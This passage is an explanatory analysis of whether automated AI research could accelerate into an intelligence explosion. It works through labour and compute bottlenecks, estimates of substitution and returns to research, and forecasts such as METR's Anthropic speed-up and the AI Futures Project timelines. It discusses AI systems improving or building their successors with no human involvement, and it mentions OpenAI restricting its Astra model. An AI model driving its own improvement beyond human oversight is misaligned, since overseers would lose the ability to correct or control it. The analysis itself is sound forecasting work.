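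Agents also have to wait for people. OpenAI's agents still often need someone to step in during long tasks, and more of the company's researchers are running four or more agents at once. If each agent works for 40 minutes and then needs ten minutes of a researcher's attention, one researcher can handle six requests an hour and keep five agents busy. If the agents become four times as fast, each needs help after ten minutes, but the researcher can still handle only six requests an hour. Two agents then produce as much as five did before, and any others wait. Making the agents even faster would not raise output, but halving how often they need help for the same amount of work would double it. OpenAI's data don't show how long its agents wait.

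### Ways around a bottleneck

The formula already assumes that people can move to whatever work remains, and when σ is near 0, the whole gain depends on this. In the invented lab, researchers go from spending 15% of their time on deciding to 44%. If the people who used to write code couldn't make research decisions, the lab would make no more decisions than before, and its research wouldn't speed up at all. AI companies employ both research scientists and research engineers, and not all good engineers have good research taste. So 2.9x could be too optimistic for a real lab even if every speed-up in the example were correct.

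A lab can also reorganise the work so that AI hands it back to people less often. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, model production as a series of steps and let firms group neighbouring steps into a chain that AI completes from start to finish. In a ten-step project where AI can do five steps, for example, a person might need 20 minutes to check its work each time it hands over. Checking would take 20 minutes in total if the five steps were next to each other, but 100 minutes if they alternated with human steps. It can therefore make sense to give AI a step that a person does better, to avoid breaking the chain.

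Demirer and colleagues find some evidence for this in the same paper. They report that the steps AI carries out tend to occur together, and that AI does less of a job when the steps it is suited to are scattered. In AI research, launching a training run comes between writing the code for it and monitoring it. Agents are still poor at launching runs, but labs may hand this step to them sooner than their success rate alone would suggest, because it would connect two tasks that agents already do.

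Reorganisation can also raise σ. A lab that has always chosen one design and built it carefully may need years to learn how to build twenty and compare them. Estimates of σ from the first year or two of coding agents could therefore understate its long-run value.

The most important reply to the bottleneck argument is that, by the same arithmetic, each further task AI takes over brings a larger gain than the last. Suppose research consists of ten equally long tasks in fixed proportions, and AI makes them infinitely fast one at a time. The first makes research only 1.11 times as fast. The fifth raises the total speedup from 1.67x to 2x, the ninth raises it from 5x to 10x, and the tenth removes the limit.

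Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, finds the same pattern in a model of research in any field. Jones assumes that machines account for a third of research spending and that σ is 0.5. Making those machines infinitely productive would make research only 2.25 times as fast. If they also took over a quarter of the tasks people do now, research would be 4 times as fast, and if they took over 90%, it would be 225 times as fast. These figures are upper limits, since no machine is infinitely productive.

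Slow progress so far is weak evidence that later gains will be small. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, economic growth accelerates only gradually for decades, then explodes around 2060 when machines take over the last weak links. Some critics accept much of this reasoning but expect machines to take over those links sooner. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor therefore predicts annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's scenario.

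In AI research, the tasks that are still slow once deciding is faster may be just as hard to speed up. If deciding in the invented lab also became ten times as fast, the overall speedup would rise from 2.9x to 4.8x when σ is near 0. Running and analysing experiments would then take more than two thirds of the time.

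## Does computing power limit what automated researchers can achieve?

Once AI has sped up coding and decisions, a lab spends most of its remaining time running and analysing experiments, and experiments need chips. To compare Muon with AdamW, the Tucano 2 team had to train two models on about 25 billion tokens each. A larger team could have planned the comparison sooner, but training would have taken just as long on the same chips.

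Suppose a lab has 10,000 chips for experiments, and a typical experiment uses 100 of them for a day. The lab can then finish 100 experiments a day. If it has 50 researchers who each propose one experiment a day, half of the chips sit idle and hiring helps a lot. If it has 500 researchers, human or artificial, four out of five proposals have to wait. The extra researchers still help, because the lab can choose the best 100 ideas out of 500. The dispute about computing power is mostly about how much this selection helps.

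OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Experiments per active experimenter at the company reached a record in August 2026, as researchers adopted coding agents. But the company's available compute had also grown considerably since 2025, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone.

### Labour and experiment compute

Economists describe such problems with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. Here the inputs are research labour L, which includes the work of agents, and experiment compute K. If we measure both as multiples of today's amounts and give them equal weight, then

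research output = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ measures how easily labour and compute replace each other, rather than how easily one task replaces another. At σ = 1 the formula again involves dividing by zero, so we use the square root of K × L instead.

If labour grows tenfold and compute stays the same, output at σ = 0.5 rises to about 1.8 times today's level. Both exponents are −1, so the bracket is ½ + ½ × 1/10 = 0.55, and output is 1/0.55.

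| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1x | 1x | 1x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3x | 30x | No limit |

The limit also depends on the weights. If compute had a weight of a quarter instead of a half, the limit at σ = 0.5 would be 4x. Redwood Research's formula for the pace of research, labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, is the σ = 1 case with slightly more weight on labour, so it has no upper limit.

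The limits also assume that compute stays fixed, but it hasn't. If the lab triples its experiment compute while labour grows tenfold, output at σ = 0.5 is 4.6 times today's, compared with 1.8 times if compute stays fixed.

### An estimate from the labs' own choices

AI companies have been choosing between people and chips for years, while the prices of both have changed. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used those choices to estimate σ. If people become more expensive relative to chips, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use more chips per person. The easier it is to replace one with the other, the further it will shift. In their model,

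ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If we plot the left side against ln(w/r), the slope of the line is σ.

Their data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from PitchBook, a business database, and training compute from Epoch AI. Wages came from financial statements where possible, and otherwise from sources such as job adverts and salary websites. They used chip rental rates for the price of compute. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024.

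The slope, which estimates the elasticity of substitution σ, was 2.58 with a standard error of 0.34. That would make it easy to substitute labour for compute and vice versa. But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models, which keep growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that replaced research compute with the number of these frontier experiments a lab could run, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

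The same history can support both answers. Suppose the price of a calculation falls to a tenth of what it was, wages stay the same, and a lab ends up using 100 times as many calculations per researcher. Counting calculations, a tenfold price change has led to a hundredfold shift towards compute, so σ is 2. Now suppose the lab's main training run has also grown 100-fold. A full-size experiment then costs ten times as much as before, and the lab runs as many per researcher as it used to. Counting full-size experiments, the lab hasn't replaced any with labour despite the higher price, so σ is 0.

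Both versions are hard to trust. If the simple one were right, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. The other version has worse data. In Whitfill and Wu's figures, research compute is always a third of training compute, so the number of frontier experiments never changes and the estimate depends entirely on changes in staff numbers. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

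They also repeated the analysis using different years, DeepMind alone and other ways of calculating prices, and describe the results as qualitatively similar. The estimates for frontier experiments stayed at or below zero in these checks. But one way of pricing compute lowered the other estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, moving it across 1, the threshold that determines whether there is a limit. The staff numbers include sales and operations as well as research, and the data end before agents did much of the work.

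More recent work hasn't settled the question. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. It concludes that compute would be a serious obstacle if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that nobody knows whether they have to. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experiment compute out of its model but warns that it could hold back progress. Whitfill and Wu hope to measure σ with randomized trials instead of inferring it from a decade in which wages, chips and models all changed together.

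### How labs divide their compute

Leading AI labs spend most of their research compute on work other than the final training runs of the models they release. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million, or 10%, paid for final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, basic research, generating training data and similar work. Epoch AI reached the same conclusion in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, after two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public.

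These figures don't match Whitfill and Wu's assumption that research uses a third as much compute as training. Epoch AI relied on press reports that put spending at $3 billion for training, $1 billion for research and $1.8 billion for running models. The reported ratio of research to training is also one to three, so much of the spending labeled "training" must have gone to experiments. The wrong ratio would bias Whitfill and Wu's results only if the true ratio had changed over the decade, because a constant factor drops out of the calculation.

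Anthropic's filing for its public offering has more recent figures. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Serving customers took at most 27% of that. Training, research and the company's own use of Claude took at least $5.93 billion, about five times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic manages all of its compute as a single pool and doesn't disclose how it divides the research part, so the $5.93 billion covers both the agents and the experiments they run.

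Total compute is also growing quickly elsewhere. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. But labs can't buy more whenever they want. Anthropic links its recent revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier, and says its customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had. If agents suddenly became ten times as productive, the supply of chips would take a year or more to catch up.

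### The case for a tight limit

The main reason to expect compute to limit research is that some ideas produce large gains only at large scale. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A mixture of experts is a network that sends each token through only some of its parameters. It might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network in a training run of 10²⁰ calculations, but 4 times as efficient in one of 10²⁵. A researcher with only enough compute for the smaller run would see a 10% gain, which noise can easily hide.

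Even after a lab has adopted such ideas, they contribute less if its training runs stop growing. Suppose a lab trains a model with 10²⁵ calculations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, using better methods. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ calculations to match the 2026 model, so the new ones look 3.3 times as efficient. At the 2025 scale, they might have been only 2.5 times as efficient. The extra gain comes from the larger training run, so the lab wouldn't get it if compute were fixed. Davidson expects this effect to be small, because labs probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time.

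One way to form a view of σ is to imagine a lab with ten times today's talent and a hundredth of today's experiment compute. With equal weights, the formula puts its research output at 2% of today's if σ = 0.5, about a third if σ = 1, and 2.7 times today's if σ = 2. Believing that this lab would achieve less than today's labs implies a σ below about 1.3. That range includes values that imply a tight limit, but also σ = 1, where there is no limit.

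### Getting more out of the same chips

Good researchers can make up for some of the missing compute. Suppose a lab loses 20 of every 100 chip-hours to bugs and uses 40 on ideas that more careful thought would have ruled out. If agents prevented all of this waste, the lab would get 2.5 times as many useful experiments from the same chips. At σ = 0.5, ten times the labour and 2.5 times the effective compute give four times the output, compared with 1.8 times from the extra labour alone. But a lab can remove this waste only once, so labour may replace compute quite easily at first and less easily later. A formula with a constant σ can't represent this change.

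Labs can also save compute by learning more from small experiments. If a lab can reliably predict large-scale results from experiments a thousandth of the size, it can try a thousand times as many ideas. Whitfill and Wu point out that this doesn't change their conclusions as long as the ratio between small and large experiments stays fixed. But if agents were better than people at judging which small results will hold at scale, their work would have the same effect as extra chips.

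More efficient code gets around the limit on computing power only if experiments don't have to grow along with the largest models. If every calculation took half as long, a lab could run twice as many experiments of a given size. But it would probably also double the size of its main training run, and if its experiments had to grow in proportion, it could run no more of them than before.

A shortage of compute has sometimes led to better methods. Epoch AI points to DeepSeek, which had less compute than the leading American labs. DeepSeek developed MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs for earlier text, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute. Labs with little compute have a strong reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it, while a lab with enormous training runs loses much more if a gamble fails. But the larger labs can check whether a new method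 works at scale, which often takes a lot of compute.

Today's agents also waste compute, for example on near-identical training runs in InnovationEval. In May's NanoGPT speedrun, agents could do thousands of runs only because the model was tiny.

### What the recent speed-up shows

If extra labour were useless without more compute, AI could hardly have sped up research at Anthropic. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson argues that a speed-up of about 2x from extra labour rules out the strongest versions of the view that compute is a bottleneck, including some that economists have endorsed. He still thinks compute could become a limit later, which he always considered more plausible than an immediate limit.

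The formula shows why the evidence so far supports no stronger conclusion. METR's estimates imply that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If we treat this as research output, with equal weights and no extra compute, labour must have grown 5.7-fold at σ = 0.5, 2.9-fold at σ = 1 or 2.6-fold at σ = 2. How much AI helps Anthropic's staff is uncertain enough that all three are plausible. The values of σ would be easier to tell apart if AI's effect doubled to 3.4x, which would take about 12 times the original labour at σ = 1 and would be impossible at σ = 0.5.

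Davidson's argument also assumes that compute growth did not accelerate, but METR's published finding on that covers only training compute. If Anthropic's experiment compute was growing faster than in earlier years, some of the speed-up came from chips rather than from agents.

METR looked directly for bottlenecks at Anthropic. According to findings Mowshowitz quotes, it saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute would prevent further progress there in the next 12 months. METR isn't confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the analysis.

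The finding is good evidence that progress at Anthropic won't halt soon, but weak evidence about σ. Anthropic has ordered far more chips, and a lab whose experiment compute keeps growing may never reach the limit it would meet with a fixed supply. A chip shortage can also slow progress without stopping it.

### Chips for thinking and chips for testing

Unlike human researchers, AI agents run on chips that the lab could otherwise use to test the agents' ideas. Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat compute for experiments and inference compute for agents as separate inputs, as did some of the older forecasting models that *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes.

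A lab gets the most research output from its chips when an extra chip would add as much by running experiments as by running agents. If an extra chip would add more by running experiments, the lab should move chips from agents to experiments until the two are equal.

To see what this implies, suppose that agents do all of the research labour and that a lab starts with half of its chips running agents and half running experiments. The agents then improve, so that each chip supplies A times as much research labour as before. With equal weights in the production function, the best split is

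chips for agents / chips for experiments = A^(σ−1)

The table shows the results if agents become ten times as productive per chip:

| σ | Output if the split stays equal | Best share of chips for agents | Output at the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 24% | 2.3x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 50% | 3.2x |
| 2 | 4.3x | 91% | 5.5x |

At σ = 0.5, a lab should move chips from its agents to experiments as the agents get better, because it has plenty of ideas but can't test enough of them. At σ = 2, it should give the agents more chips so they can think at length about a small number of experiments. Being able to move chips also raises the limit at σ = 0.5 from 2x to 4x, because a lab whose agents needed almost no chips would have twice as many for experiments.

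A real lab's choices could therefore provide some evidence about σ. If Anthropic or OpenAI published how it divided its chips between agents and experiments as its agents improved, a falling share for agents would suggest that experiments are the scarcer input. The evidence would be imperfect, because better agents also take over new tasks, which is a good reason to give them more chips whatever σ is.

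Agents probably still use a fairly small share of OpenAI's compute. October's median user ran $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. If the research organisation had 3,000 people (an invented number) who each used that much for 250 days a year, the total would be $1.8 billion, less than 4% of the company's $50 billion compute budget. Heavy users raise the average above the median. In August, a tenth of OpenAI's researchers already used more than $7,000 a day, and if all 3,000 used that much, their agents would take about 10% of the budget. These shares could grow quickly, since the median user's spending quadrupled between mid-August and October.

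Research and customers compete for the same chips. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.29 billion in revenue and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, or almost $7 of revenue for every dollar spent serving them. Because customers are waiting for capacity, each chip Anthropic gives to agents or experiments costs it income now, in exchange for a better model later.

### How easily chips move between uses

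All of this assumes that a lab can move its chips freely. OpenAI's restrictions on its Astra model in August 2026 inadvertently tested that assumption. In the week when Astra-class models lost 59% of their computing power, the computing power used by other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

We can calculate from these percentages that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the compute in OpenAI's analysis, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers also told the company that they had found other uses for chips freed by the restrictions. OpenAI expects the same whenever a new control frees compute, and says that discussions about the pace of AI should include how best to use the freed compute.

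The figures cover only reinforcement learning, and they show which work used the chips, not how useful the new work was. Researchers had not yet run the experiments they ranked below the Astra work, presumably because those experiments were worth less to them. Results from a smaller or older model may also not apply to Astra.

Compute was much less flexible a few weeks earlier. When OpenAI restored its training service under heavy restrictions after the July shutdown, the compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. The restrictions applied to the training environment rather than to a single model, so teams could not avoid them by switching models.

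## Could faster AI research feed on itself?

A lab can't quickly get ten times as many chips, but better software lets it do more with the chips it has. Suppose a lab's chips can run 10,000 AI agents. If researchers halve the computation each agent needs, the same chips can run 20,000. If the extra agents help halve it again, the lab can run 40,000, and so on.

I. J. Good described this kind of loop in the 1960s but did not say how fast it would run. According to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky later argued that the loop could lead to an intelligence explosion, while critics such as François Chollet replied that diminishing returns would prevent a rapid one. Economists' models of growth make this disagreement more precise. AI already helps to build AI, so some kind of loop exists. The question is whether it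 could keep accelerating without more chips or people.

### When does each improvement come faster than the last?

Let A be software efficiency, the amount of useful work a lab gets from a given amount of computation, and let R be research input. In a standard model,

growth rate of A = k × R × A^(−1/r)

Here k is a constant. More research means faster progress, but the last factor slows it as the software improves, because the easy improvements are gone. The number r, called the returns to research effort, determines how quickly progress slows. It is the number of times A doubles when total research to date doubles.

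Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, so that R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(1 − 1/r). Each doubling of A gives the lab twice as many automated researchers, but the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. At r = 2, the work goes up by a factor of only 1.4 while the workforce doubles, so progress speeds up. At r = 0.5, the work goes up fourfold and progress slows down.

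If the first doubling takes four months, the model gives these results:

| r | First three doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4, 8, 16 | 341 years |
| 0.8 | 4, 4.8, 5.7 | 8.2 years |
| 1 | 4, 4, 4 | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 4, 3.6, 3.2 | 2.1 years |
| 2 | 4, 2.8, 2.0 | 1.1 years |

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1, but the change around 1 is gradual. A lab with r = 0.8 would complete ten doublings of software efficiency, a gain of about 1,000 times, in eight years, which most people would still call very fast progress. So how far r is from 1 matters more than which side it is on.

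The r = 2 series can't continue forever. Its doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 13.7 months, making the software infinitely efficient. That is impossible because every useful task needs at least some operations, and a chip can perform only a limited number per second. Practical limits would probably come much earlier. The eleventh doubling would take less than four days, while training a large model can take weeks or months. At some point r has to fall, but the formula doesn't show when.

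The formula also assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but people or agents working at the same time often duplicate each other's work. Economists allow for this by raising R to a power λ (lambda) below 1. The threshold stays at r = 1, but both acceleration and slowdown become gentler. With λ = 0.5 and r = 2, each doubling takes 84% as long as the last, instead of 71%.

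### Are ideas getting harder to find?

If research input and efficiency both grow steadily, r is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) apply this to the whole US economy in *Estimating Idea Production*. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, so r was about 0.27. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues had estimated a similar value, 0.32. At that value, doubling research input raises productivity by only about 25%.

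Bloom and colleagues' *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) is the best-known evidence for diminishing returns to research. In one of its examples, keeping up the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

The same example still gives a high value of r, about 5, because the number of transistors doubled about 21 times over those four decades or so, while research input doubled only about four times. Progress can therefore accelerate even as ideas get much harder to find, if the number of researchers grows as quickly as the technology improves, which isn't possible with human researchers but might be with automated ones.

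The US figure is also less certain than it looks. Erdil and colleagues point out that research input and productivity have a correlation of 0.974, which makes it hard to separate the effect of more researchers from the effect of harder ideas. For that purpose, 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations. They couldn't rule out that the measured research input had no effect on productivity.

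Software is a closer comparison. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers keep public records of their tests. They measured efficiency by the reduction in computing time needed to play at a given strength, and research input by the number of tests per day. They estimated r at 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.1. They also studied four other kinds of software, but had much less data on them and got very wide ranges.

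The chess result measures returns to experiments more than returns to thinking, because a test consists mostly of a computer playing games. The result also depends on how one treats rare breakthroughs. Stockfish improved suddenly in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. A steady trend would not have predicted that jump, and a lab's history may contain several like it.

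### Estimates for AI itself

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) applied this framework to AI research. They assumed that AI had taken over all of the research, and thought the evidence leaned towards r being above 1.

In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) took r to be between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. They estimated about a 60% chance that full automation would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten years of progress.

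These models treat research input as a single quantity, so enough poor researchers can replace a brilliant one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli argues that this is hard to believe. It would mean, for example, that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

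Tadepalli therefore divides improvement in AI into two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does per chip on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the lab has enormous numbers of agents waiting for people to do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the lab has to spread the same chips over more tasks. An explosion requires returns above 1 on both, and the lower return determines how fast it proceeds.

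| | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Returns on capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Returns on efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The capability estimate is based on METR's time horizons and an assumption about how common very long research tasks are. The efficiency estimate is based on earlier studies of how quickly AI software has improved. Tadepalli ran simulations with values drawn from the plausible ranges, and an explosion happened in 49% of them.

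That 49% is probably too high as a forecast. The model leaves out the need for experiment compute, which could only make an explosion less likely. METR's tasks mostly have clear answers, so progress on them may also exaggerate how quickly AI is learning tasks that need judgment. And some of the simulated explosions would be slow at first. In the simple model above, r = 1.07 makes each doubling only about 4% shorter than the one before.

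### Why the range of estimates includes 1

Most of the uncertainty comes from measurement. Estimates of how quickly AI software becomes more efficient differ by a factor of about ten, and this rate matters more than anything else in Tadepalli's model. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

Research input is just as hard to measure. If software efficiency doubles 1.5 times a year, r is 1.5 when research input doubles once a year and 0.75 when it doubles twice a year. The staff of a few leading labs has grown much faster than the number of AI researchers worldwide because the labs started small, so counting only lab staff gives a lower r.

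The estimate of r also depends on whether we count the compute used for experiments. Labs have used more and more compute for research, and some of the progress came from that. An estimate that counts only researchers attributes that progress to them, which makes r too high.

A shortage of experiment compute would also raise the value of r needed for an explosion. Suppose labour and experiment compute matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is 1. If the supply of chips is fixed and labour rises in step with A, research output rises only with the square root of A, so the threshold for r is 2 instead of 1. At r = 1.2, the first three doublings would take 4, 5.0 and 6.3 months, instead of 4, 3.6 and 3.2.

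If σ is below 1, no value of r is high enough. Extra labour pushes research output towards a ceiling while improvements keep getting harder, so progress eventually slows. Whitfill and Wu call this the compute bottleneck objection to an explosion driven by software alone. Better software could get around the bottleneck by reducing the compute each experiment needs, as long as experiments don't have to grow along with the largest models.

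### From a doubling of progress to superintelligence in a year

In November 2026, METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before led several forecasters to expect an explosion much sooner. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers themselves must have sped up far more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation. The argument, which starts much like Redwood Research's formula, has three steps:

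1. Faster researchers improve the methods but not the size of training runs, so for overall progress to double, the methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because METR's figure and AI's share of it are uncertain.
2. If labour and experiments matter equally for better methods, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or 4 to 9 times.
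3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so it takes a growing speed-up just to keep the new pace. After several months of this, the speed-up might be about 10 times.

A tenfold speed-up would be as if Anthropic's researchers had ten days for every day that passed outside. If that speed-up led to better models, and those models led to a larger speed-up, what Cotra calls the "naive extrapolation" would give superintelligence within a year.

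The tenfold figure depends heavily on the starting estimate, as Cotra acknowledges. METR's central estimates imply that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. If methods account for two thirds of progress, the second step then gives a labour speed-up of about 4x. METR's low estimate, a 1.3-fold acceleration, gives only about 2.1x even if AI caused all of it. Cotra cites the 12x uplift that Anthropic's staff reported as support, but that number comes from informal polls.

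A bigger problem with extrapolating is that the acceleration may not last. The third step assumes that ideas get harder to find as progress speeds up, and if they get harder quickly enough, the acceleration will die away instead of compounding. Whether it does depends on r, and we can't learn much about r from a single year of faster progress, especially when the lab's compute was also growing.

### A forecast that moved to 2027

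The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, tried to work out the consequences of METR's estimate in more detail. Its main milestone is the "Superhuman AI Researcher", a system that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that AI would probably reach this milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed its development. It also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

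They used several methods:

| Method | Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's work at each automation level | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
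| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

The methods behind these dates rely heavily on data from one company over roughly the same period, so the agreement between the dates is weaker evidence than it seems. If METR's figure or the staff reports are misleading, several of the dates will be wrong.

Several of the simpler methods also leave out the feedback loop, so the 2027 forecast doesn't depend on r being above 1. AI could take over all of the research simply because recent trends continued. But r matters a great deal for what would happen next. Davidson's toy model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if software alone can drive an explosion.

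The February date is the least reliable. In August, even the version of the model with the most aggressive assumptions gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7x speed-up by November. Fewer than 40 of 1,000 runs would therefore pass the filter, and those would be the most extreme. A result that unexpected may mean that the world is on an extreme path or that something in the model is wrong. The forecast moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2x in May. Lifland and colleagues looked into why their model had missed but reached no strong conclusion.

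The group's forecasts have moved a lot in both directions. In December 2025, its model's forecast for superintelligence was 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported faster progress in coding agents than the three had expected. Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a company would fire all its software engineers to keep, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, the group's forecast dates had moved only slightly earlier, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

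After METR's report, Lifland's median forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 in one step, as quoted in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). That article also predicts rapid progress, but it puts the chance of reaching the milestone in 2027 at a bit less than 50% and cautions that some people may be overreacting. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but a forecast that can move by three years in three months could easily move again.

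### Other forecasts and their reasons

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in May 2026 that there was at least a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Clark bases this estimate on public evidence that AI can already do most of the engineering. Big new ideas are rare, and Clark thinks AI could keep improving itself without them, though more slowly. Clark expects the first demonstration to come within a year or two and to involve a small model, because leading models cost far more and depend on many people's work.

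This forecast of full automation is compatible with any value of r. Even in a lab that runs without people, each improvement could be harder to get than the last.

Ege Erdil, first author of *Estimating Idea Production* and now a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave a 10% to 20% chance of an explosion in the next three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%. Erdil doubts the feedback loop itself because, with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data, better AI would have to keep finding much better uses for both over many tenfold improvements. He doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in that. Kokotajlo thinks that AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot.

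The two agreed that even Erdil's probability is high enough to need a serious plan. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. That is sooner than Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu predicted in 2025, when they told Patel that they expected artificial general intelligence to take three decades, although the milestones aren't quite the same. Patel's forecast in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) is between the two sides. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, after arguing for more than a year that AI's poor ability to learn on the job was holding it back.

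Charles Jones also expects a slower path because of weak links, though Jones and Tonetti's estimate of explosive growth around 2060 is for the whole economy, not an AI lab. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) argues that AI will spread gradually like other technologies, but accepts that recursive self-improvement could be an exception. It denies only that any single achievement in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work.

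### Why the same evidence persuades nobody

At the workshop in July 2025, Toner and colleagues found that experts often talked past one another because they had different pictures of how automation would go. They describe four of these pictures, and the last column of the table adds what we could expect to see in each case.

| Picture | What happens | What we would see |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI takes over more and more research, and each gain speeds up the next | Progress keeps accelerating even when staff and compute grow no faster |
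| Fizzle | AI takes over more and more research, but its gains shrink | Agents do far more work while the pace levels off |
| Amdahl's law | AI speeds up some tasks but can't do others | People spend their time on the same few tasks year after year |
| Expanding pie | Progress keeps creating new tasks that only people can do | People do work that wasn't on anyone's list before |

Early data fit all four. We would expect Anthropic's faster progress both at the start of an explosion and after a one-time gain from automating the easy tasks.

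Each side can also explain away results that seem to count against it. For example, AI systems at the time of the workshop were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict a quick improvement. Similarly, someone who expects fast progress could see the rapid automation of coding as the start of a general trend, while someone who expects slow progress could argue that coding is unusually easy to specify and check, so AI is only reaching the next obstacle sooner.

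They also disagree about how an explosion in AI research would affect other fields. Some participants thought that an AI able to do all AI research would soon be good at nearly everything. Others thought it would need a lot of new data, or slow trial and error in the real world, before it could do much in medicine or manufacturing. Kokotajlo expects AI's need for large amounts of data to shrink quickly once research accelerates. If so, the speed of the feedback loop would also determine how soon AI could do much in those fields.

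### What would separate the forecasts

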